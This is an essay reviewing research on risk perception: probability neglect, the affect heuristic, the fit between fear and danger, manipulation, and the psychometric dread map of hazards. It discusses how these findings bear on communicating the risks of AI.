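# Fear and the Size of a Risk: Probability Neglect, the Affect Heuristic and AI Risk Communication

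## Fear, risk and the question of fit

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and feel about things that might harm them. Since the 1970s, its researchers have compared laypeople's fears with accident records and expert estimates, and the fears often don't match. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) gives the standard example: many people fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are much more likely. This mismatch matters to anyone who has to warn or calm the public. A scientist, company or government can arouse a great deal of fear about the dangers of artificial intelligence, or almost none, using only true statements. Whether the audience's fear is the right amount depends partly on the facts about the danger and partly on the philosophical question of what makes an amount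 of fear right.

### Two hazards with the same expected harm

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a chemical, a machine or an activity. Its probability is the chance that the harm happens within some period, and its severity is how bad the harm would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, the average loss per period over many periods.

An imaginary town has a tank of toxic gas at its edge and a badly lit road junction in the middle. Each year the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that would kill 1,000 people, and the junction has a 1 in 10 chance of a crash that would kill one.

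- Tank: 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year
- Junction: 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths a year

On average, each hazard kills one person in the town per decade. The leak, with its cloud, sirens and sleeping families, is much easier to picture than the junction, and a town meeting would probably spend most of its evening on the tank. That isn't obviously a mistake. Some people think a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand spread over many years, and the multiplication above gives no weight to that view. Philosophers disagree about what the size of a fear has to match, and expected harm is only one candidate. Still, the example shows that two hazards with the same expected harm can differ enormously in vividness.

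### Affect, fear and judgment

Much of the psychology concerns affect, which is milder than fear. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) describes affect as a "faint whisper of emotion", a quick sense that something is good or bad, which a person may have without noticing it. The word *treasure* prompts a slight pleasant feeling and the word *hate* a slight unpleasant one. Fear is a full emotion, with a pounding heart and an urge to get away. A person can have negative affect towards pesticides for a lifetime without ever being afraid of them. Slovic and his colleagues argue that people use such feelings as a shortcut when they judge risks and benefits, which they call the affect heuristic.

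Incidental affect is a mood or emotion that influences a judgment of risk but comes from something other than the hazard. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Tversky in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for floods, disease and other causes of death than people who had read happy ones. The effect also depends on the kind of bad mood. Raghunathan and Pham found that anxiety pushed people towards options with low risk and low reward, while sadness pushed them towards options with high risk and high reward. Work by Schwarz and Clore suggests that such effects shrink or disappear once people trace the mood to its real source, though at least one later study complicates that finding.

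A feeling also differs from a judgment. The judgment that the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking is a belief that can be true or false, while fear of the tank is a state of mind and body. The two usually go together, but not always. People with phobias are the clearest case. The anxiety researcher David Barlow described his patients as "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear" in situations they found very hard. Milder versions are common. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes travellers who stay home after an air crash while admitting that the statistical risk is extremely small.

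Some of those travellers aren't frightened when they decide. They expect that flying would make them anxious, and they would rather avoid that. Loewenstein and colleagues call this an anticipated emotion, one that a person forecasts and counts among the consequences of a choice. An anticipatory emotion is the dread or worry that a person feels while deciding. What is new in their theory depends on this difference. A traveller who weighs the unpleasantness of a nervous flight against the value of the trip may be calculating quite well, but one whose present dread settles the matter isn't calculating in that sense.

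### The risk-as-feelings hypothesis

In most earlier theories of risky choice, a person estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, combines the estimates, and acts on the result. These theories treated feelings as a by-product, or as anticipated regret and disappointment, which the person estimates like other outcomes. Loewenstein and colleagues kept this calculation but argued that feelings also affect behaviour directly. On their account, evaluating a risk produces feelings, which in turn alter the evaluation, but feelings can also arise straight from the situation. When a person's feeling about a risk differs from their considered judgment of it, the feeling often drives what they do.

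The paper concedes that if feelings and judgments always had the same causes, this would be a redescription of the old theories. Its argument therefore depends on showing that the causes differ. One difference is vividness. Nisbett and Ross contrasted the sentence "Jack sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident" with a version in which a semi-trailer rolls onto Jack's car and crushes his skull. Jack dies in both, but the second version arouses more emotion. Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther found that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from "all possible causes", although the broader policy also covers terrorism. The narrower policy can't be worth more, whatever the probabilities, but the death it covers is easier to picture.

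Probability is the other difference, and the more important one for anyone who communicates risk. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that emotion responds to a mental image of the outcome, which stays much the same whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. In a study by Weber and Hsee, participants stated the most they would pay for various risky investments and how worried each one would make them. The prices varied with the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry ratings showed no statistically reliable response to them. This evidence is only suggestive, because finding a significant effect on price (F = 4.64) and a nonsignificant one on worry (F = 1.69) does not show that the two effects differ, and neither is large given the test's more than 6,600 degrees of freedom.

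The evidence that feelings then drive behaviour is uneven in quality. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine riding in a taxi with a drunk driver when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. The students rated themselves as more worried than the average student would be (3.71 against 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) and as more likely to get out (2.93 against 2.39). Those who reported a larger gap in worry also tended to report a larger gap in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that students like to think of themselves as sensible and answer both questions accordingly.

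In a card game run by Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, players drew from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that they lost money overall, and the other two paid $50 and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex understood the game and wanted to win, yet after a loss they went back to the dangerous decks sooner than other players did, and they often went bankrupt. The other players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, before reaching for a dangerous deck, but the patients did not. The patients seem to have known the risk without feeling it. Loewenstein and colleagues admit that such evidence falls short of proof, since the same brain damage could have caused both the missing emotion and the bad choices.

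They add that the patients did badly because the experimenters had set up the risky decks to pay less on average. Had those decks paid more, the fearless patients would have come out ahead. Loewenstein and his co-authors see something similar in retirement saving, where fear has kept many employees in bonds while shares earned far more over the long term. Because fear helped people in the experiment but hurt these savers, the hypothesis gives no general reason to trust or distrust fear.

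The theory's claim that feelings can arise with almost no thinking remains contested. A sudden noise can frighten people before they know what made it, and electrical stimulation of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, produces foreboding about nothing in particular. Sunstein accepts such findings but doubts that they explain much about fear of most everyday risks, because a fear of pesticides or nuclear power, for example, rests on beliefs about them. He seems right, but this doesn't undermine the main hypothesis, because a fear can begin with a belief about what might happen and still depend little on how likely that outcome is.

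### Fitting fear and manipulation

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* gives the example of envying a rival's promotion, which is fitting, but not if the envy persists after one learns that the rival was never promoted. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous and the fear is in proportion to the danger, so blind terror of a wasp is unfitting for most people even though wasps sting. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that a thing is fearsome when it merits fear, not merely when it causes it. Fit is also separate from usefulness and morality. A surgeon's fear during a difficult operation may fit the danger exactly and still be bad to have. D'Arms and Jacobson gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to the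 inference that a feeling is inaccurate because it would be wrong to feel it. Not everyone separates fit from morality so sharply. Vida Yao argues that many familiar moral assessments of emotion escape their objection, and Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that when Jonas wrote that people "ought" to fear for future generations, he was not simply making a claim about fit. Fit is still the relevant standard for how much fear a given risk warrants.

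Fit matters in practice because one account of manipulation depends on it. According to Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that govern them. For emotions the main ideal is appropriateness, so whether an emotional appeal is legitimate or manipulative depends on whether the emotion it aims at fits. On this view, describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight isn't manipulation, but stirring up anger at a friend who had to cancel a picnic is, because the occasion calls for only a little regret. Noggle also counts it as manipulation to make something more salient than its relevance warrants. If Jack tries to win an argument about where to spend the holidays by reminding Jill that she may lose her job, he manipulates her even if her anxiety fits her job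 prospects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes rivals to this view, including theories on which manipulation bypasses or undermines reason and others on which it is a kind of pressure. Graphic warnings about smoking are a problem for theories of bypassed reason, because they may add no new information and yet don't seem manipulative. Defenders can reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but they still have to say which ones. Theories of pressure explain nagging and peer pressure better than Noggle's does, since the target need not have any faulty belief or emotion. The fit view is therefore incomplete as a definition of manipulation, but this matters less for messages about hazards, which mostly work by changing what people believe, notice and feel.

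It is harder to say whose standard of fit applies. Noggle uses the influencer's own. On his view, a campaigner who sincerely thinks that terror is warranted does not manipulate people by spreading it, however wrong he is about the danger, just as a sincere flat-earther does not lie. The campaigner may still be to blame for something else, such as holding a reckless belief. Other philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys prefer an objective standard, but Noggle doubts anyone can supply one. The choice of standard affects whether sincere alarmists count as manipulative, but even a sincere speaker needs some measure of how much fear is right.

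Noggle's general formula doesn't give a workable standard for when fear is appropriate. He writes that negative emotions, including fear, are appropriate for someone who wants something to be true and believes that it is false or unlikely. Residents of the imaginary town want the tank to hold, and they rightly believe that it almost certainly will. Read literally, the formula would make any fear of the tank inappropriate, along with fear of most of the disasters that people sensibly insure against. Noggle allows that the conditions differ between emotions, and fear plainly needs conditions of its own.

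If fear ordinarily ignores probability, the gap is serious. Suppose a safety officer describes the leak accurately and vividly, and the residents end up as frightened as they would be if the chance were 1 in 100. Their reaction is right at either probability if fear only has to match severity. But if fear has to match expected harm, their reaction can't be right at both, because one risk is a hundred times the other. Until someone states which measure applies, nobody can say whether the officer was aiming at a fear that fits.

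Fear can be too strong or too weak for the risk. Sunstein traces both errors to what he calls probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is. It leads people to worry too much about remote harms, but it can also lead them to treat a risk as nonexistent when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. Reassurance therefore needs the same scrutiny as alarm. On Noggle's account, an official who tries to make residents calmer than he thinks they should be is manipulating them too.

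Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often change behaviour, but far less than standard theory predicts when emotions are involved. He makes an exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability, where attending to the worst case may be a sensible policy. Some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI are arguably of this kind, which makes it much harder to say how much fear of them is too much or too little.

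## How a feeling stands in for judgments of risk and benefit

People who can't estimate a hazard's probability will still say how risky it is when asked, often within a few seconds. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, the habit of answering from one's overall feeling about a thing. If the same feeling also determines how beneficial the hazard seems, then news about its benefits should change how dangerous people think it is, even if the news doesn't mention danger. Experiments have mostly shown this effect, with one persistent exception, but they provide much weaker evidence that feeling causes it.

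### One feeling, two answers

Suppose that the gas tank in the imaginary town belongs to a fertiliser plant, and a pollster asks a resident how risky the plant is. According to *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), the question calls up an image, perhaps of a yellow cloud drifting over rooftops. Past experience has tagged the image with a good or bad feeling, in this case a bad one. The resident relies on that feeling to call the plant very risky, without looking up accident rates or weighing arguments. When the pollster then asks how much the plant benefits the town, the resident relies on the same feeling and gives a low rating, even though the danger of a leak doesn't affect the wages the plant pays.

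Most things call up several images, some with positive tags and some with negative ones. Finucane and her co-authors call this collection an "affective pool". They took the idea of tagged images from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. They took the claim that feelings often come before reasons from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who held that "I decided in favor of X" may mean little more than "I liked X". They call the process a heuristic because consulting an overall impression is quicker and easier than going through a list of pros and cons, especially when the judgment is complicated or the person is busy. They don't claim that people always judge this way.

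Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit tend to rise together across real activities. An activity with large benefits may be safe or dangerous, but one with small benefits is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it if it were. In surveys going back to 1978, however, the activities people rate as riskier tend to be the ones they rate as less beneficial. People tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This pattern would arise if people based both ratings on a single feeling, since they would rate a technology they liked as high in benefit and low in risk.

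How surprising the pattern is depends on which activities researchers put on the list. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020), 41 Swedish students rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities on 7-point scales. Taking ecstasy averaged 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit, while reading averaged 1.42 and 6.10, and few people would call those ratings mistaken. Across all the activities, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The argument about bans doesn't make this correlation more surprising, because the list includes cocaine and shoplifting, which are illegal but which people do anyway. A strong inverse correlation over a list like this may largely reflect the activities themselves.

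Better evidence comes from comparing different people's views of the same hazard. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic did this in 1994 and found that the inverse relation depended on a person's general attitude. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. This fits the heuristic, but a correlation can't show that the liking came first. Someone might dislike nuclear power because they have thought about it and concluded that it is dangerous and not worth having.

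### Hurrying people

Finucane and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, one of which used time pressure. Weighing pros and cons takes time, so people in a hurry should rely more on the feeling, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit should get stronger. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides and surfing, for their risk and benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they clicked on an answer. The other 26 had no time limit.

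When ratings were averaged over students, the correlation between risk and benefit across items was −0.80 under time pressure and −0.75 without it. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. These correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance even in a one-tailed test (t = 1.64). The contrast was clearest when the researchers took each item separately and tested whether students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. Those correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and 19 of the 23 changed in the predicted direction. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

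This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The same few students rated all 19 items, so the items don't count as 19 separate results. Time pressure also sped students up less than one might expect. Those under pressure spent about 101 seconds on the risk ratings and the others about 127, a difference of little more than a second per item. Among students without time pressure, those who rated an item as more beneficial were barely more likely to call it safe. Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many items. Finucane and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants were rushing through a long session, or that Americans and Australians see these hazards differently.

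If time pressure strengthens the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, a reflective temperament should weaken it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and most people first think the ball costs ten cents. Among the 41 students in the study, those who did better on the puzzles showed a weaker inverse relation, with a correlation of 0.44. After the researchers adjusted for intelligence, the correlation fell to 0.32 (p = 0.043), and skill with numbers and probabilities made no difference. With so few students and eight cognitive measures, the link with reflection could easily be chance, and the researchers themselves advise caution.

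### Changing one judgment by informing people about the other

The second experiment of Finucane and colleagues is the more important one for risk communication. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that the risks were high, another that they were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that they were low. Each text kept to its own subject. The high-risk text on nuclear power described Chernobyl and plutonium waste, for instance, while the high-benefit text described independence from oil imports. (The paper gives the number of students as both 213 and 219, and the sizes of the groups add up to 219.)

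If people judge risk and benefit by one overall feeling, a text about either should change their ratings of both. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits, which the text hadn't mentioned, rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Four kinds of text were tested for each of three technologies, and in ten of the twelve comparisons the rating for the quality not mentioned in the text moved as predicted. The two exceptions were texts describing the benefits of nuclear power and food preservatives as low.

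Finucane and colleagues summarise the twelve comparisons with a correlation of −0.75 between the shift in the rating that the text addressed and the shift in the other rating. The effect was smaller than this figure suggests, because the correlation measures how closely the average shifts line up, and even small shifts can line up closely. Individual students' ratings followed the pattern much less consistently. The text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the wrong way in 23%.

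Two decades later, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance and used a statistical model that accounts for each person judging three technologies. On the original measure, the relation was somewhat stronger than before, at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The average changes in the rating that the text didn't mention show the size of the effect better.

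| What the text claimed | Rating it didn't mention | Predicted change | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of these are real effects of moderate size. A campaigner who frightens people about a technology can expect them to think it less useful too, and a company that advertises a product's uses can expect people to worry somewhat less about its dangers. But telling people that a technology isn't much use did not make them think it riskier, even though the texts convinced them that the benefits were low. The original experiment had two exceptions of the same kind, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

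Efendić and colleagues suggest that facts about low benefits may be too dull to change how people feel. The low-benefit text on nuclear power, about energy conservation and generators attached to factory boilers, is dull. But the high-benefit text, about diminishing fossil fuels and rising demand for electricity, is hardly more stirring, and high-benefit texts did lower judged risk across the three technologies. Nobody in either experiment rated the texts for emotional force, so the suggestion is untested.

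### Whether a feeling is responsible

The replication shows that information about risk changes judgments of benefit but, as Efendić and colleagues say explicitly, it doesn't show that the information does so by changing a feeling. Neither they nor Finucane and colleagues measured how people felt about nuclear power or preservatives before and after reading, so other explanations remain possible.

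One alternative explanation, raised in the original paper, is that people asked to rate risk may report how risky the thing is after allowing for its benefits. Finucane and colleagues call this "net riskiness" and admit that it could explain what Alhakami and Slovic had found. Time pressure is a reasonable test of this explanation, because hurry should interfere with deliberate subtraction. The experiment with the texts is not a reasonable test, though Finucane and colleagues offer its result as evidence against a cognitive explanation. They assumed that a person reasoning coolly would leave the risk rating alone after reading only about benefits, but someone who subtracts benefit from risk would lower it, just as the affect heuristic predicts. Both explanations fit the first three rows of the table but not the fourth. The evidence for feeling over subtraction therefore comes mainly from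 the time-pressure experiment, which was small and which Efendić and colleagues did not repeat.

People who have just called something dangerous may also hesitate to praise it because they want their answers to agree. Skagerlund and colleagues ran an online survey with a final sample of 575 young Swedish adults, of whom 195 rated 64 activities only for risk, 193 only for benefit and 187 for both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people gave both ratings and −0.86 when different people did. Those who saw only one scale had no earlier answer to agree with, so a wish for consistency can't have produced the pattern in their ratings. But the list runs from hard drugs to drinking water, and even people who reasoned carefully about each activity would produce an inverse relation across it. In the experiments with texts, everyone gave both ratings twice,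 so a wish for consistency could have influenced those ratings.

A third possibility is that people reason from how markets and regulators work. They may assume that a dangerous technology still on sale must be worth a lot to somebody, and that a nearly useless one still on sale is probably quite safe. This logic would make judged risk and benefit rise and fall together, so it can't explain the inverse relation. It might explain the exception, in which readers who learned that a technology had few benefits lowered their risk rating very slightly. Efendić and colleagues mention sensitivity to the real relation between risk and benefit as one possible explanation, and add that it could exist alongside a strong influence of feeling. It is not obvious, though, why people would reason this way about low benefits and not about high risks.

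The availability heuristic is a more established rival to the affect heuristic. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, or by how many they can recall. When Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked people which of two risks kills more people a year, two of the four mechanisms they tested matched the answers best, and neither requires any feeling about the hazard. In one, people recall deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, called regressed frequency, people have a rough sense of how often each kind of death occurs, but their estimates are pulled towards the average.

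*How do People Judge Risk?* (Efendić, 2021) compared the effects of availability and affect. The study asked 143 Americans to judge 11 causes of death, from Alzheimer's disease to house fires. For each cause, a computer chose at random whether to ask for two or eight examples of people they knew who had died that way, and whether to show an unpleasant picture, such as a cancerous stomach lining. Participants then estimated how many Americans the cause kills each year and how much public money the state should spend to save one person from it. Asking for eight examples instead of two raised the median estimate from 25,000 deaths to 30,000, and the median sum from 40,000 to 50,000. The pictures had no reliable effect on either answer.

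The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the pictures barely changed people's feelings, lowering them from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Most causes of death are unpleasant to think about even without a photograph. Asking for examples was also a problem, since people couldn't think of any in 63% of cases, and the effects of asking were small (standardised differences of 0.20 and 0.17). Efendić also compared people by what they felt and recalled. The number of deaths they could recall predicted their estimates of frequency much better than their feelings did, but only feelings predicted how much they would spend to save a life. He tentatively proposes that recalling deaths worsens people's feelings, which then raise their judgments, but the statistical support for this is marginal.

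These results limit the affect heuristic more than they refute it. Availability probably better explains how people guess a death toll, which is a question about frequency. Memories of accidents could also explain why reading about Chernobyl makes nuclear power seem riskier, but not why it makes nuclear electricity seem less useful. Something has to connect the judgments of risk and usefulness, and an overall good or bad impression is still a plausible candidate.

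It is unclear whether that impression is a feeling. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, count unconscious feelings as affect, and it is hard to tell an unconscious feeling from an opinion that something is good or bad. Efendić and colleagues raise a related worry that people may interpret "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", in which case the risk and benefit scales partly measure the same thing. These doubts hardly matter for predicting how the public will react to a message, but they do matter for anyone who hopes to correct the public's judgment by calming its feelings, because that only works if the feelings came before the judgment.

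### Fear and anger from other sources

The feelings in these experiments are about the hazard itself. Incidental affect, such as gloom after reading sad newspaper stories, has another source, and its effect on the link between risk and benefit is unclear. Efendić and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt at the time and found a slightly stronger inverse relation among the more cheerful ones. They note that in a 2014 study, Västfjäll and co-workers put people in a bad mood and found that this strengthened the relation. The two findings may not conflict, because few of the American participants felt bad, but both are weak evidence.

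Researchers have done more work on whether different bad moods have different effects. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 and 2001 that fear and anger, though both unpleasant, have opposite effects on how dangerous the world looks, because each emotion brings its own way of seeing a situation. Fear comes with a sense that things are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger, like happiness, comes with a sense of certainty and control. People carry these outlooks over to unrelated judgments, so frightened people should judge risks to be high and angry people should judge them to be low. They called this the appraisal-tendency framework.

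Three of the four studies in their 2001 paper compared people who were generally prone to different emotions. In a study of 75 students, fearful people preferred a policy with a guaranteed outcome in an imaginary epidemic, while angry people were more willing to gamble. In a study of another 601 people, fearful people were pessimistic about their own chances in life, while angry people were as optimistic as happy ones. A study of 118 people found that this difference between fearful and angry people was much smaller for events that were clearly controllable or clearly uncontrollable. The researchers induced the emotions only in the fourth study, so only that study could show cause and effect.

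In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendić and Feldman repeated the first three studies, but not the fourth, with 780 Americans. Independent reviewers had accepted their plan in advance. Participants filled in scales for each emotion and then estimated how likely they were, compared with similar people, to experience 23 events such as a heart attack, a car accident or a doubled income. Across all the events, the results favoured Lerner and Keltner. In a regression that separated each emotion's influence from that of the others, more fearful people were less optimistic (a coefficient of −0.21) and angrier people were more optimistic (0.22).

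The overall figure combines opposite results for good and bad events. Angrier people were more optimistic about good events, such as getting rich or gaining statewide recognition (0.68). They were more pessimistic about bad events (−0.20), which are what people usually mean by risks, and fearful people were almost equally so (−0.22). The optimism of angry people also appears only after the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted correlation between anger and overall optimism was −0.15, so angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall, partly because they also tend to be fearful and unhappy. Lu and colleagues added hope, which the framework treats as an uncertain emotion like fear. They found that hope went with optimism, although the framework had led them to expect pessimism about ambiguous events.

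The results for choices differed from those for estimates. The replication used an epidemic problem like the original one, but multiplied the number of lives by a thousand because the study took place after COVID-19 arrived. Angrier people again preferred the gamble, but fearful people were no more cautious than anyone else. Lu and colleagues point out that this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on incidental emotion by Bartholomeyczik and co-authors, which found that anger made people more willing to take risks but found no evidence that fear had an effect. Frightened people may therefore expect worse outcomes without acting more carefully. Angry people are somewhat more willing to gamble, but the replication gives no reason to think that they see dangers as smaller.

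## Why some hazards are dreaded more than their death tolls suggest

If people judge hazards by how they feel about them, it matters which hazards arouse strong feelings. In the 1970s Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and their co-workers looked for features of hazards that explain why people react to them so differently. They asked people to rate many hazards on many scales and looked for patterns in the answers, a method researchers now call the psychometric paradigm. Its best-known product is a map of hazards with two axes, dread and unfamiliarity. The map has held up fairly well as a summary of average opinion, but it describes individuals much less well. Very few studies have placed AI on it.

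### How a hazard gets its place on the map

The original study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), covered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise online in 2013 with 75 Americans and nearly the same wording, and published the results in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016). These are the average ratings from 2013 for four of the 30 items.

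| What a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles | Food colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People take on the risk involuntarily | 5.08 | 2.88 | 3.04 | 3.47 |
| The harm comes later | 4.39 | 2.36 | 2.23 | 5.65 |
| Those exposed don't know the risk | 3.59 | 2.63 | 2.14 | 5.04 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.47 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | 2.19 | 2.68 | 4.41 | 4.18 |
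| The risk is old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.47 | 5.70 | 4.07 |
| It kills many people at once | 5.97 | 6.00 | 4.10 | 2.56 |
| People dread it | 5.28 | 4.49 | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 5.57 | 4.68 | 2.60 |

The nine scales overlap a good deal. Across the 30 items, the ones people dreaded more also tended to be the ones they thought more likely to kill (a correlation of 0.75) and to kill many at once (0.68). Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few underlying dimensions that could produce such correlations. Each scale has a loading on each dimension, which works like a correlation between the two. The analysis of the 2013 data found two dimensions. The first had high loadings for dread (0.90), being uncontrollable (0.88) and killing many at once (0.85). The second had high loadings for being unknown to those exposed (0.98), new (0.88) and unknown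 to science (0.85). Together the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

Researchers place a hazard on the map by converting its average ratings to standard units and combining them using weights based on the loadings. Nuclear power's dread rating is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average for the 30 items, and its controllability rating is about 2.4 below, so it sits far along the dread axis. Its ratings for knowledge are closer to average, and it ranks only tenth on unfamiliarity.

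The names of the axes are the researchers' interpretation, and they fit the 1978 axes less well than the later ones. Fischhoff and his co-workers originally called the dimensions "technological risk" and "severity". In the loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber reprint, the dread scale was related about equally to both (0.67 and 0.60). Voluntariness was strongly related to the unfamiliarity axis in 1978 (0.89), but by 2013 it was related equally to both axes.

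### What dread predicts

Of the scales in the 1978 data, only dread (0.64) and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal correlated significantly with how risky people thought a hazard was. In his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, Slovic reported that laypeople saw a hazard as riskier, and wanted it more strictly regulated, the higher it stood on the dread axis. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely. Part of this disagreement may be over the meaning of "risk", since some people take it to mean expected deaths while others also have catastrophe and lack of control in mind. Ratings can't settle whether those extra considerations are mistakes or reasonable concerns, because that is a philosophical question.

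People's ranking of the 30 hazards by risk had changed little by 2013, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Perceived risk still rose with dread, but it fell about as much with unfamiliarity, which contradicts the common idea that strange hazards look riskier. This is because the familiar hazards on the list include handguns, smoking and fire fighting, which are plainly deadly, while the obscure ones include food colouring and preservatives, which seem fairly harmless. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk, which leaves room for other influences. Commercial aviation came second on the dread axis, yet people gave it a risk score of only 34, against 50 for motor vehicles, perhaps because they know that cars kill more people.

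It is harder to tell which of the nine scales explain perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine into one statistical model, dread and fatality no longer had significant separate effects. The model also predicted higher perceived risk for newer hazards and for hazards that the people exposed understand better, although people usually understand new hazards least. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, such estimates are unreliable.

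The link between perceived risk and demand for safety measures did not replicate. Participants in both studies said how many times safer each activity would have to be before its risk was acceptable. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions for the hazards that seemed riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. But on average, the 2013 participants apparently wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer and were content with handguns, which they had ranked as the riskiest item. Two separate groups gave this same odd pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mislabelled rows could explain it, but the paper doesn't discuss this possibility. Until someone repeats this part of the study, the 2013 result is weak evidence that the public has stopped wanting protection from the risks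 it rates highest.

### Averages and individuals

All these correlations are between averages, and averaging can make a weak relation look strong. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is the sum of an opinion everyone shares and a personal quirk. The quirks have four times the variance of the shared opinions, and a person's quirk on one scale is unrelated to their quirk on another. If the shared opinions about dread and risk correlate at 0.8 across hazards, a single person's ratings will correlate at only 0.8 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.16. Averaging over 75 people divides the variance of the quirks by 75, which raises the correlation to 0.8 × 1/(1 + 4/75) = 0.76. A reader who sees only the 0.76 may think that one person's dread of a hazard predicts their rating of its risk much better than it does.

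People disagree a lot about how hazards rank on dread and controllability. The coefficient of concordance measures how similarly people rank hazards, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In 2013 it was 0.28 for dread and 0.24 for controllability. Most of the 1978 values were between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because the people surveyed then, members of one civic organisation and their husbands, had more in common than the 2013 online sample.

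Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested the criticism more directly. They asked 382 people to rate 24 hazards, including nine related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The two dimensions appeared clearly in the averaged data, but the individual data gave them only "modest support".

Results for single hazards are also mixed. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed how Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, ratings of dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences went together, as did ratings of how unknown the risk was to the public and to scientists. For two of the four, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. Both axes therefore seem to have a stable core, but control and voluntariness are less consistently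 part of them.

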